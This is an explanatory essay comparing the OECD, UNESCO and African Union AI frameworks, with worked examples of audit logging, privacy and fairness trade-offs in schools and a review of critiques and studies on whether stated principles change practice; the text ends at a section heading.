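# From AI Principles to Working Systems: The OECD, UNESCO and African Union Frameworks and Their Use in Education

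## What the OECD, UNESCO and African Union texts say

Governments, companies and international bodies have published many statements about how people should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Most are built around principles, which are general statements of what AI should respect or achieve, such as "AI should be transparent" or "AI should be accountable".

Three of these statements have large groups of states behind them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 mostly high-income countries, adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The African Union, whose members are the continent's states, adopted a Continental AI Strategy in 2024. All three are soft law, meaning internationally agreed texts that set expectations but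 that no court can enforce.

The OECD, UNESCO and African Union texts are more specific in places than critics of AI principles suggest. These critics object that such principles remain conceptual because they seldom specify how to build, run or check a particular system.

### The OECD Recommendation

The OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. According to the OECD's timeline, G20 leaders endorsed AI principles based on the OECD's in June 2019.

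An OECD Decision binds all members except those that abstain, but a Recommendation is not binding. The OECD describes a Recommendation as "a political commitment", with the expectation that governments "will do their best to implement" it. Countries outside the OECD can also join the Recommendation on AI, and eight had done so by December 2023, according to a report that the OECD (2024) prepared for its Council: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Egypt was the only African state among them. In a May 2024 statement, the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union. Saudi Arabia has joined since, according to Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*.

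The Council addresses the adhering governments and "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including organisations that deploy or operate one. A school that runs an essay-marking tool is therefore an AI actor. The pupil whose essay the tool marks is a "stakeholder", a wider class that includes everyone an AI system affects.

The text has two parts. Its first part contains five values-based principles, which concern all stakeholders:

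- **1.1** Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- **1.2** Respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, including fairness and privacy
- **1.3** Transparency and explainability
- **1.4** Robustness, security and safety
- **1.5** Accountability

The other part makes five recommendations to governments: invest in AI research and development; foster an inclusive ecosystem of data, computing and connectivity; shape a policy environment that works across borders; build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market; and co-operate internationally.

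The Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate content. The revision of 3 May 2024 added language on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and spelled out what information AI actors should give people. It also introduced the idea that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves. The Council expanded the wording on traceability, the ability to follow an output back to the data, processes and decisions behind it, and moved it under "Accountability", which the OECD report had called the most appropriate place for it.

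### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (printed edition 2022) in Paris on 23 November 2021. According to a UNESCO brochure, all 193 member states approved it by acclamation. Fewer took part in the drafting. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) counts around 300 participants from 102 member states at the negotiating sessions of April and June 2021. The United States, an OECD member, attended as an observer because it did not then belong to UNESCO.

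States apply the UNESCO Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". The Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments* describes UNESCO recommendations in general as non-binding, but says states have a political and moral obligation to implement them. The Recommendation addresses member states both as users of AI and as the authorities that write the rules for it. It also offers guidance to all AI actors, a term it uses more broadly than the OECD's text does. UNESCO's examples include universities, researchers and end-users, so a student who types a question into a chatbot counts as an AI actor.

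The text that UNESCO (2021) adopted has three layers. At the top stand four values, which UNESCO treats as "motivating ideals": human rights and dignity; the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles "unpack" those values:

- proportionality and do no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
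- sustainability
- the right to privacy, and data protection
- human oversight and determination
- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- awareness and literacy
- multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration

The UNESCO Recommendation sets out eleven areas of policy action below its values and principles: ethical impact assessment, ethical governance, data policy, development and international co-operation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being. An impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system may affect and how, which an organisation usually carries out before using the system.

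Most of the area on education and research concerns teaching people about AI: literacy programmes, basic skills, ethics curricula for every level of schooling, and the training of researchers. Only paragraph 104 deals with AI as a tool for teaching. It provides for "strict requirements" on systems that monitor learners, assess their abilities or predict their behaviour, but does not specify those requirements. Such systems should support learning without weakening pupils' cognitive abilities or extracting sensitive information, and nobody should misuse the data learners provide, for commercial purposes or otherwise. Under paragraph 62, governments should have oversight authorities monitor the effects of the systems they acquire for "human rights-sensitive" uses. The examples include law enforcement, welfare, employment and health care, but not education.

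Some provisions of UNESCO's Recommendation are specific enough that a lawyer could check a national statute against them. The Recommendation says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that states should not give AI systems legal personality.

### The African Union strategy

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) at its session in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July 2024. The African Union Commission prepared the strategy with technical support from UNESCO, and its governance chapter recommends UNESCO's ethical impact assessment.

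It is a different kind of document from the other two. Its subtitle is *Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity*, and much of it concerns how African countries can obtain the electricity, data, computing power, skills and money that AI needs. Ethics and risk take their place within that programme. Eight guiding principles introduce it:

- local first, meaning African solutions to African problems
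- people-centred AI
- human rights and human dignity
- peace and prosperity
- inclusion and diversity
- ethics and transparency
- co-operation and integration
- skills development, public awareness and education

Only one of the eight has transparency in its title, and the text under that heading covers bias, inequality and loss of culture but includes nothing on what an operator should disclose.

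Several of the African Union's fifteen action areas concern the uptake of AI in the public sector, in priority sectors such as agriculture, health and education, in private companies and among start-ups. Others cover the datasets and computing, skills, research and investment this requires. Three deal with co-operation within Africa, a stronger African voice in global AI governance, and partnerships with other regions. The remaining four cover governance and regulation, information integrity and media literacy, ethical principles, and technical standards for safety and security.

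The strategy creates no legal duties of its own, unlike the African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection, a treaty that entered into force in June 2023. Member states carry "the ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning the strategy into national plans, on a timetable that runs to 2030. The African Union also makes requests of its own Commission, the private sector and development partners.

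The African Union is in one respect more practical than UNESCO on education. Its planned actions include "validation mechanisms", at national level and within institutions, to verify AI systems before schools adopt them. A ministry could act on this as soon as it decided what a system must do to pass.

### The wording side by side

All three frameworks address transparency, accountability and human oversight. On traceability they part ways.

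| | OECD | UNESCO | African Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | "meaningful information, appropriate to the context" | People "should be fully informed" when AI makes or informs a decision | Public registers of the AI systems in use in member states |
| **Accountability** | AI actors "accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems" | Responsibility "should always ultimately be attributable to AI actors" | Regulations that "foster accountability and transparency" |
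| **Traceability** | "traceability, including in relation to datasets, processes and decisions" | Designs "should ensure auditability and traceability" | No direct counterpart in the guiding principles or the governance chapter |
| **Human oversight** | "capacity for human agency and oversight" | AI "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability" | "independent institutions to conduct oversight on the use of AI" |

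The OECD and UNESCO provisions on transparency both focus on the person affected. Under the OECD's principle 1.3, people harmed by an output should receive enough information to challenge it. UNESCO adds that a person should be able to take the matter to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. The African Union proposes public registers that would list the AI systems in use, the groups they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain. Of these passages, this one comes closest to specifying what a record should contain. But because the registers would record which systems exist, a student who disputes a mark would not learn from them what the system did with her essay.

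"Human oversight" means different things in the three frameworks. In the OECD text, it mainly means that people can intervene in a running system, especially under principle 1.4, which calls for them to be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. UNESCO focuses mainly on responsibility. It holds that it should always be possible to trace a decision to a person or legal entity, and that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to machines. UNESCO also extends the term to "inclusive public oversight". In the African Union's governance chapter, institutions provide oversight by enforcing standards and giving people redress. A college could therefore have oversight in the African Union's sense, because a national regulator exists, even if none of its teachers can stop its chatbot.

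The texts come closest to engineering on traceability. Under the OECD's clause 1.5(b), AI actors should be able to trace datasets, processes and decisions over the system's whole life, so that someone can analyse the outputs and answer inquiries. UNESCO's paragraph 43 calls for technical and institutional designs that make systems auditable and traceable, particularly where they may conflict with human rights. Paragraph 53 includes auditability, traceability and external review in the oversight that an ethical impact assessment should establish. Paragraph 55 connects auditability and traceability to investigating and redressing harm. The African Union mentions auditing in its chapter on safety and security, but there it means toolboxes for examining information systems and protecting them against cyber threats.

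The OECD and UNESCO clauses address audit trails, but they leave out details that a software team would need: which events a system should record, how long its operator should keep the entries, and who may read them.

Under clause 1.5(b) of the OECD text, traceability should be "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art". Suppose two universities run the same tutoring chatbot. One stores every exchange for five years, together with the version of the model that produced it, and lets an ombudsman read the file. The other keeps a weekly count of sessions and deletes everything else overnight. Both could claim to meet the clause. The first has the better case, since a weekly count would hardly help anyone analyse an output, but the second has not clearly breached it. The OECD's wording on oversight, transparency and accountability is qualified in a similar way.

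More recording is not always better. Northern's archive would hold years of students' questions, some of them personal, and UNESCO warns in paragraph 104 against systems that extract sensitive information from learners. UNESCO acknowledges in paragraph 11 that there may be tensions between its principles and leaves them to "a contextual assessment", so in practice the university has to decide.

All three organisations leave the detail to others. UNESCO looks to future international standards for "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency" and expects member states to set "clear requirements" for transparency and explainability. The OECD asks governments to promote technical standards and instructs its own committee to write practical guidance. The African Union plans "practical tools and standards" for developers and for deployers, the organisations that put a system to use.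 The OECD and UNESCO have since published tools to go with their principles.

### From a principle to evidence

According to paragraph 48, UNESCO's eleven policy areas "operationalize the values and principles". UNESCO mainly means government policy here, such as frameworks, laws and assessment procedures. For the people who build or run a system, the word has to have the narrower meaning of turning a principle into requirements, controls and evidence for that particular system.

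A requirement is a statement about that system which someone can test and find met or unmet. A control is a technical feature or working procedure that makes the system meet the requirement. Evidence is a record or test result that lets someone check whether the control worked. An imaginary university department that uses AI to propose marks for essays might go through the sequence like this:

- **Principle.** AI actors should ensure traceability.
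- **Requirement.** For every mark the system proposes, the department can produce five items within two working days, for twelve months after the examination: the essay, the marking guide, the version of the model, the proposed mark, and the name of the teacher who accepted or changed it.
- **Control.** The software writes the first four items to a log when it proposes a mark. It adds the teacher's name when the teacher decides, and it releases no mark to a student without that name.
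- **Evidence.** The log itself, and the result of a check. The examinations officer picks 50 marks at random and asks for the records. Forty-nine come back complete and one lacks the model version.

The department has failed its requirement, which covered every mark, and it knows what to fix. Nobody could have concluded this from the principle alone. The figures don't come from the three frameworks either. The twelve-month period, for example, is a choice, and a department whose students have two years to appeal would need a longer one.

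A statement is conceptual rather than operational if two honest people with full access to the same system could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it complies. By this test, "AI actors should ensure traceability" is conceptual, as the two universities showed. The African Union's register is partly operational. Anyone can see whether a country has one and whether it lists incidents, but two people might well disagree about which software counts as AI and belongs on it. The OECD's wording on overriding a system would become operational once someone specified who may stop the system, by what means and how quickly.

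An audit is an examination of a system against stated criteria, by its operator or an outsider. A system is auditable if its builders have made it possible to inspect, whether or not anyone has inspected it. The marking system was auditable from the day it began keeping a log, but the audit took place only when the examinations officer drew her sample. She could conduct it only because the requirement specified what a complete record should contain. Paragraph 43 of the UNESCO text includes "audit" among the mechanisms of accountability and treats "auditability" as a property of the design, but it supplies no criteria for the auditor to apply.

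## Why the principles are stated so generally

Nyaaba, Kyeremeh and colleagues (2026), in *GenAITEd Ghana*, present a prototype chatbot for training teachers in Ghana. In introducing it, they write that most of the OECD, UNESCO and African Union texts and the accompanying guidance on education "remain conceptual, lacking operational mechanisms for implementation in low-resource or multilingual contexts".

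That sentence combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: the wording is too abstract to settle what a given system must do, the organisations provide no way of getting from the wording to a working system, and both problems are worse where money is short and people speak many languages. The three texts support much of the first claim, with exceptions such as UNESCO's stand against social scoring and the African Union's public registers. The other two claims need separate evidence.

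### The source behind the claim

Nyaaba and colleagues cite no source when they first make the claim. In their discussion, they call it a longstanding critique and cite a single opinion paper, Kiemde and Kora's *Towards an ethics of AI in Africa* (2021), which reviews what African and diaspora researchers have written on AI ethics.

The paper gives the claim little support. It appeared online on 4 October 2021, seven weeks before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation and almost three years before the African Union adopted its strategy, so it could not have assessed either. Kiemde and Kora mention the OECD principles once, in a list of examples. When they call some proposals "difficult to implement", they are referring to those of African and diaspora researchers, and they attribute the difficulty to developers, judges and officials having no training in ethics.

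*Ethics of AI in Africa* (Yilma, 2025) describes a common concern among scholars of AI ethics that Western values may come to dominate because Western institutions wrote most international guidelines. This concern has little to do with how specific a guideline is, since a guideline from anywhere can be precise or vague.

Güzelergene, Cinar and Nayir (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, offer better support. They compared five documents on AI ethics, one each from UNESCO, the OECD, the European Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of Europe. Two researchers coded the texts independently and agreed closely. The team found that the documents share the same values, above all transparency, responsibility and trustworthiness, but differ in how they try to achieve them. UNESCO relies on education and capacity building, the OECD on flexible co-ordination among its members,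 the two EU institutions on binding rules, and the Council of Europe on human rights law. The team calls the distance between agreed values and actual practice an "ethical implementation gap".

This confirms that agreement on values does not produce agreement on methods. It also counts against part of the claim by Nyaaba and colleagues, who see no mechanisms where Güzelergene and colleagues find several. Güzelergene and colleagues go too far in calling these mechanisms incompatible, since a ministry can both train its officials as UNESCO suggests and obey a binding law. Their sample does not include the African Union's strategy or any document specifically about poor or multilingual countries.

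### Where the generality comes from

Texts that many states must accept tend to lose detail. If a draft clause obliged schools to keep AI records for two years, one government might object that its privacy law sets a shorter limit, another that it cannot pay for the storage, and a federal state that its provinces are responsible for schools. All three could sign if the drafters removed the number. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that the variety of interests pushes any search for common values towards abstraction, and warns against mistaking a compromise on wording for real consensus. Mittelstadt infers this from the results and does not trace it through drafts or minutes. There is some testimony from inside a similar process in Europe. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) quotes a member of a European expert group who called its guidelines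 "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague".

National lists show a similar pattern. In the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles*, Japan and South Korea both include privacy, accountability and transparency. Japan adds fair competition and innovation, and South Korea adds solidarity and the common good. Different countries can easily adopt the shared terms because each can attach its own priorities to them.

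The lack of enforcement also matters, though less directly. As O'Hara (2026) writes in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, "there is no legal demand to be ethical". Binding laws also contain vague expressions, such as "reasonable care", but courts apply them to real disputes, and over the years their judgments make the meaning more specific. No court does this for a soft-law text, so wording that starts out vague is likely to stay vague. Drafters can still write clear soft law, as UNESCO's position on social scoring shows.

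All three frameworks also cover every sector, and a rule that suits marking exams would make no sense for a spam filter or a crop forecast. *From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) discusses a distinction between generalist principles, which apply everywhere, and domain-specific ones, such as Microsoft's 2018 principles on facial recognition. Domain-specific principles can give more detailed guidance. But breadth explains only part of the vagueness, since UNESCO's paragraph 104 deals only with education and still doesn't specify its "strict requirements".

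Some of the words would be hard to define in any setting. Mittelstadt calls "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can sincerely and reasonably interpret them in conflicting ways. These interpretations can conflict mathematically. Suppose a college uses software to flag students who are likely to fail a course. Of 100 evening students, 40 will fail, and of 100 day students, 20 will. In each group, the software flags three quarters of the students who will fail, and three quarters of its flags are correct. A flag is therefore equally reliable for both groups, which is one reasonable idea of fairness.

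Among students who will pass, however, the false-alarm rates differ. The software wrongly flags ten of the 60 evening students who will pass, or 17%, and five of the 80 day students who will pass, or 6%. These errors are among the 40 evening students and 20 day students it flags in total. An evening student who is going to pass is more than two and a half times as likely to receive a false warning, and could reasonably complain of discrimination. As long as the failure rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, no adjustment can make all three measures equal across the groups. The college has to decide which measure matters most, and it can't settle that by appealing to "fairness" alone.

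### Logs and privacy in a school

Principles can also conflict with one another. Munn, drawing on the researcher Krijger, distinguishes this from tension within a principle, such as that between the two kinds of fairness. Accountability and privacy are a clear example of conflicting principles in education, because accountability favours keeping records, while privacy favours data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more personal data than a purpose needs. Nyaaba and colleagues include both data minimisation and audit logs, in separate rows, in the table they use to assess their prototype.

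Suppose a secondary school gives its pupils an AI tutor for history homework. The school logs every exchange in full, with the pupil's name, the time and the model version, so that it can answer for what the tutor tells them. In March, a girl asking about the Great Depression mentions that her father has lost his job and started drinking. In June, a boy's parents complain that in March the tutor gave him a false account of the Depression, and that he lost marks for repeating it.

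The full log lets the school read the disputed answer and settle the complaint. It also leaves the girl's remark where any member of staff with access can find it. The school has other options, each with a cost:

| What the school keeps | The boy's complaint | The girl's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, for a year | Staff can read what the tutor wrote | Staff can read it too |
| Only times and model versions | Staff can confirm that he used the tutor, but not what it wrote | The school never stores it |
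| Everything, for 30 days | The text has gone before the parents write | It disappears in April |
| Everything, with codes in place of names | Staff can find the exchange if someone holds the key | Her description of her family may still identify her |

The school could combine some of these. It might keep the text until the deadline for complaints has passed and require two senior staff to approve each search. That would reduce the risk to the girl, but until the deadline someone could still leak or misuse her remark. Pupils may also ask fewer questions if they know that staff can read them.

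Which AI tutor records a school should keep depends on how long parents have to complain, how old the pupils are, what the tutor is for and how well the school protects its files. UNESCO couldn't know these details when writing for 193 states, and it asks only for a contextual assessment. It could still have required every school to decide which records to keep, write down its reasons and tell pupils what it keeps. That rule would be general but still testable, because an inspector could check whether the document exists.

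### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

General principles have worked reasonably well in medicine. Doctors and medical researchers have used four of them for decades: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Many AI guidelines resemble this list, which has lent them some credibility. Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in 2019 that this credibility is undeserved. He thinks the principles work in medicine because of the conditions around them, four of which AI development lacks. Some parts of his argument have held up better than others.

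In medicine, doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers and the people their systems affect share no such aim, and a company's main duties are to its shareholders. This has changed little. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems largely as product-safety law regulates products, and it does not make a developer the fiduciary of the people its system assesses.

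Education is a partial exception. Mittelstadt's argument allows for this, since he accepts that a commitment to the public may be implicit in public institutions. Schools exist for their pupils, and teachers have professional duties towards them. A school can therefore provide the common aim that its software company lacks, but it may have little influence over suppliers further down the chain. The Ghanaian prototype, for instance, relies mainly on a commercial language model from OpenAI, which has no professional relationship with Ghana's student teachers.

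Medicine also has a **professional history**. The American Medical Association issued its first code of ethics in 1847, and the profession has revised its standards many times since, often after scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the crimes of Nazi doctors, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Software engineers also have codes, but Mittelstadt finds them short and theoretical, and AI developers come from many disciplines with no shared tradition. Seven years was too little time to develop a comparable tradition, but some habits have begun to form, such as publishing "model cards" that report how a model performs under different conditions and "datasheets" that record where a dataset came from.

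The history of medicine also allows a less pessimistic reading, because its detailed norms took more than a century to develop and broad principles were in use for much of that time. A lack of settled norms in a young field is therefore weak evidence that principles cannot help produce such norms.

The third item on Mittelstadt's list is **proven methods for turning principles into practice**. In hospitals, this is mostly done by ethics committees, licensing boards and institutional policies, and clinicians seldom consult the principles directly. For AI, Mittelstadt found methods that academics had tried but few that companies had tested under commercial pressure. Many methods now exist. *AI virtues* (Hagendorff, 2020) describes a "practical turn" in AI ethics, with frameworks that give separate guidance for each stage of development, from the business case to monitoring after release. *From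 AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) sets out a three-step process for high-risk uses, developed for defence, in which an independent ethics board derives specific criteria from given principles.

It is unclear whether these methods work. Hagendorff complains that many of the new frameworks are only more detailed codes of ethics, and the experiments on whether codes change developers' decisions are not encouraging. Mittelstadt adds that accepting a principle does not logically entail accepting a requirement that someone derives from it, and more methods would not change this. For example, a ministry can endorse "transparency" without endorsing a rule that pupils must see the marking guide, so someone has to justify that rule separately.

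Finally, medicine has **legal and professional accountability**. A negligent doctor can lose a malpractice case and their licence. In 2019, AI developers faced little comparable accountability outside data protection law. This part of the argument has dated the most, at least in Europe, where the AI Act came into force in August 2024 and classes systems that evaluate students' learning as high-risk. The Act's effect is still limited because a later amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). AI developers also do not need a professional licence, which Mittelstadt suggested for high-risk work.

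Elsewhere the situation is closer to the one he described. Yilma notes that African governments have mostly adopted AI strategies rather than AI laws. Data protection laws address some of the same issues, but Kiemde and Kora cite a 2019 study that found comprehensive privacy legislation in only 17 of the African Union's 55 member states, including Ghana.

Mittelstadt concedes that principles have not fully succeeded in medicine either. His comparison is strongest as an argument about institutions, since principles alone did not make doctors accountable and will not make software companies accountable.

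### The charge that principles are useless

Munn, of Western Sydney University, goes further and calls AI principles "meaningless" because their key terms can be interpreted in almost any way. He points out that even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as a contribution to sustainability. He also calls the principles "isolated" because the industry and the education system around them mostly ignore ethics, so developers may never notice an ethical question. He calls them "toothless" because nothing happens to those who break them. In 2019, for example, Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects against the company's own principles, but gave the council no power to stop a project.

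He thinks this suits companies because they can practise "ethics washing", publicising their principles to improve their reputation and put off regulation while carrying on as before. He concludes that principles are dangerous as well as useless, because they draw money and expertise away from better work.

Ethics washing is a serious risk, and vague wording makes it easier. The supplier of the school's history tutor could advertise "accountable AI in line with the OECD principles", and a head teacher could not easily show that the claim was false.

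The stronger conclusion is harder to defend. Munn assumes that effort spent on principles is taken from other work, but he gives no figures for the effort either requires, and the two can support each other. His practical proposals include transparency, auditing, clear lines of responsibility, and documentation for datasets and models. The OECD and UNESCO texts already include transparency, accountability and traceability, so on these points he is asking for existing principles to be put into practice. Much of his evidence also concerns companies writing rules for themselves. A company that drafts its own principles can choose ones that don't constrain it. It has less control over a text that states negotiate, although it can still quote that text selectively.

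His doubts about turning principles into practice depend partly on how much he expects. He stresses that designers must build complex social ideas into a model or product, and he doubts that they always can. But a requirement can be testable without prescribing a technical design. A rule could require the college with the flagging software to choose a measure of fairness, publish that choice and report the results for both groups. An outsider could then check whether the college had complied, even though the rule would not settle what fairness is.

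### The case for general wording

The three frameworks would probably have had fewer signatures, or none, if they had set precise rules. Agreement on broad terms is still useful. It gives a parent in one country and a regulator in another the same words for a complaint, and a government that openly rejects those terms is expected to explain why. The benefit is modest and depends on people using the words.

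General wording also lasts longer. Yilma observes that principles written for a particular use can fall behind the technology, while generic ones can continue to apply. The OECD Council wrote its five principles in 2019, before chatbots were in wide use, and the principles still apply to chatbots. A 2019 rule on how many words of a chatbot's output a school must store would have become outdated sooner. But the Council had to revise the text twice within five years, so general wording reduced the need for revision without removing it.

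Principles can also prepare the way for binding law. In the European Union, an expert group published ethics guidelines in 2019, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force three years later. Yilma describes such principles as "a temporary way station" on the road to permanent regulation. The OECD framework contributed directly to the Act, whose definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's revised wording. This history counts against the charge that ethics principles serve only to prevent regulation, although legislators might have passed the Act without the guidelines, and might have passed it sooner.

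Soft law does not reliably become binding law, either. Yilma compares AI principles with "Internet bills of rights", the declarations of digital rights that campaigners, companies and some governments have issued over the past two decades. A few led to legislation, notably Brazil's Marco Civil of 2014. Many new declarations appeared after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance in 2013, but interest then faded. Yilma expects interest in AI principles to fade too unless some institution takes charge of clarifying them and keeping them in use. The OECD and UNESCO are better placed than most campaign groups to do this because they have permanent staff and regular dealings with governments.

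The last argument for general principles is that they leave countries free to make their own choices. A precise global rule on AI in schools would have to settle questions that countries legitimately answer differently, such as whether parents may read a teenager's exchanges with an AI tutor. This argument should appeal to critics who find the existing texts too Western, because if the same drafters added detail, they could also add more of their own assumptions. Nyaaba and colleagues used that freedom themselves when they tied their chatbot to Ghana's curriculum.

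### What survives of the critique

The defence explains why the drafters wrote in general terms, but it does not help a school decide what to do. The complaint that principles alone cannot guide the design or inspection of a system therefore still holds. The complaint about enforcement also holds in countries with no binding rules on AI, and in the European Union until its high-risk duties apply. The claim that principles are useless is too strong, although ethics washing remains a good reason to distrust anyone who cites a principle without stating a requirement.

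The source that Nyaaba and colleagues cite gives weak support to the claim about poor and multilingual countries, but there is a better argument for it. General wording leaves the work of specification to whoever uses the text, and that work does not shrink with the user's budget. Their prototype converts speech to text in English, Twi, Dagbani and Ewe. The OECD's principle of robustness plainly applies to it, but somebody still has to decide how many words the system may get wrong in Dagbani before a college should refuse to use it, and then find Dagbani speakers to run the test. A college that teaches only in English can often rely on tests that others have already done, while one that works in four languages has to set four times as many error limits, often with fewer people.

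## How far stated principles change practice

Organisations mostly set such limits and run such tests internally, so outsiders rarely see this work. Researchers have therefore studied it indirectly, by reading what companies publish, testing whether a code of ethics changes developers' answers, counting the available tools and interviewing practitioners. These studies show where efforts to apply principles tend to stop, but not what the OECD, UNESCO or African Union texts caused, because none of them compares similar organisations that did and did not follow those texts.

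### What 2,972 companies disclose

The largest of these studies, *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. It presents the first results of the AI Company Data Initiative, a project that asks companies how they use and govern AI. The Foundation, the charitable arm of the information company Thomson Reuters, developed the questionnaire with UNESCO and based it on UNESCO's Recommendation.

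| What the company publicly reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment of AI | 28% |
| Ability to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Adherence to an AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
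| A formal registry of its AI models | 2.7% |

Companies report strategies and committees far more often than working procedures. Only about 80 companies mention a model registry, although at its simplest this is just a list of the models a company uses. Ethical language is much more common. Thomson Reuters reported that, in an earlier batch of 1,000 companies, 71% of those with an AI strategy included principles such as "ethical" or "safe".

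The UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*, a launch notice for the study, rounds the share of companies that name a framework to one in ten. The study gives 28.7% in one place and 13% everywhere else, and its breakdown by sector fits the lower number. Of the companies that name a framework, 53% cite the EU's AI Act. The next most common are a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, at 12%, and the international ISO/IEC standards, at 10%. The OECD principles and UNESCO's Recommendation were also options on the questionnaire but ranked lower, so each was named by at most about 40 of the 2,972 companies. A company may still follow them indirectly, for example through a national policy that draws on them.

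The project team used a large language model to fill in the questionnaire from each company's public documents, such as annual reports, governance pages and privacy policies. The team did not inspect any AI systems. Answers were based only on explicit statements, and the team coded anything incomplete or ambiguous as "insufficient information". Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries, but the description of the method gives no error rate.

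This procedure measures what companies disclose. Suppose a software company tests whether its essay-marking tool gives lower marks to pupils writing in a second language, finds a problem, fixes it and keeps the study confidential. A competitor never runs such a test. Both are among the 72% of companies that do not report an impact assessment. Fowler (2026), the Foundation's director of responsible business, states in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* that these companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

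A company can also announce assessments that it carries out badly or not at all, so the share of companies that do the work could be higher or lower than 28%. Differences between groups are equally hard to interpret. Among companies worth at least $50 billion, 60% report an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion. Large companies have more staff for AI governance, but they also publish more documents for a language model to read.

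The sample was also not random, because the team gave more weight to sectors where it judged the risks to workers and human rights to be higher, and favoured large companies within each sector. Only 48 of the companies are African, and because the team ranked companies largely by stock market value, the sample leaves out state schools and public universities. The study supports the limited but useful conclusion that, for most large companies, an outsider cannot tell from public documents whether principles have led to procedures.

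### An experiment on a code of ethics

An experiment can test more directly whether stated principles affect decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the best-known such experiment on software developers, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional body whose code covers computing in general.

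The researchers asked participants to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group learned that the ACM code was central to the company's culture, saw a short version and could open the full text. The control group learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios, many adapted from dilemmas that developers had posted online. In one, the developer could either download company data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. Participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any scenario, among either students or professionals. Excluding two students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result.

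This result makes it unlikely that showing developers a code once has a large and consistent effect on what they say they would do, though smaller effects remain possible. In the scenario on collecting user data, 29 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose the second option (59%), against 26 of the 56 in the control group (46%). The 95% confidence interval for this 13-point difference is about −6 to +32 points. Across 11 scenarios, some differences of this size will arise by chance, but a real effect could also go undetected in groups this small.

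Some scenarios left little room for improvement. On the hard drive question, 32 of the 34 students in the control group already chose to stay at the office. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement, rather than with no mention of ethics. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and a developer who gives the right answer in a questionnaire may act differently when a manager is pressing to meet a deadline. A code that a company enforces may also work differently from one that its staff read once.

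*Ethics of AI*, a review of 27 studies by Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021), states McNamara and colleagues' finding too strongly. It says the code had "no impact" on ethical decisions, whereas McNamara and colleagues wrote that they had found no evidence of an influence.

The experiment by McNamara and colleagues loosely repeated a 1998 study of business students by Cleek and Leonard, which also found no significant effect. Results from other fields are more mixed, and they cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present. No one seems to have directly replicated their experiment with software developers.

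An incidental finding suggests that a specific case may influence developers more than a general rule. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. None of the nineteen students who recognised the case said they would build the software, while students who did not mention it were more willing to. However, the study did not randomly assign students to know about Volkswagen, so those who followed such news may have differed in other ways.

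### Which principles had tools in 2022

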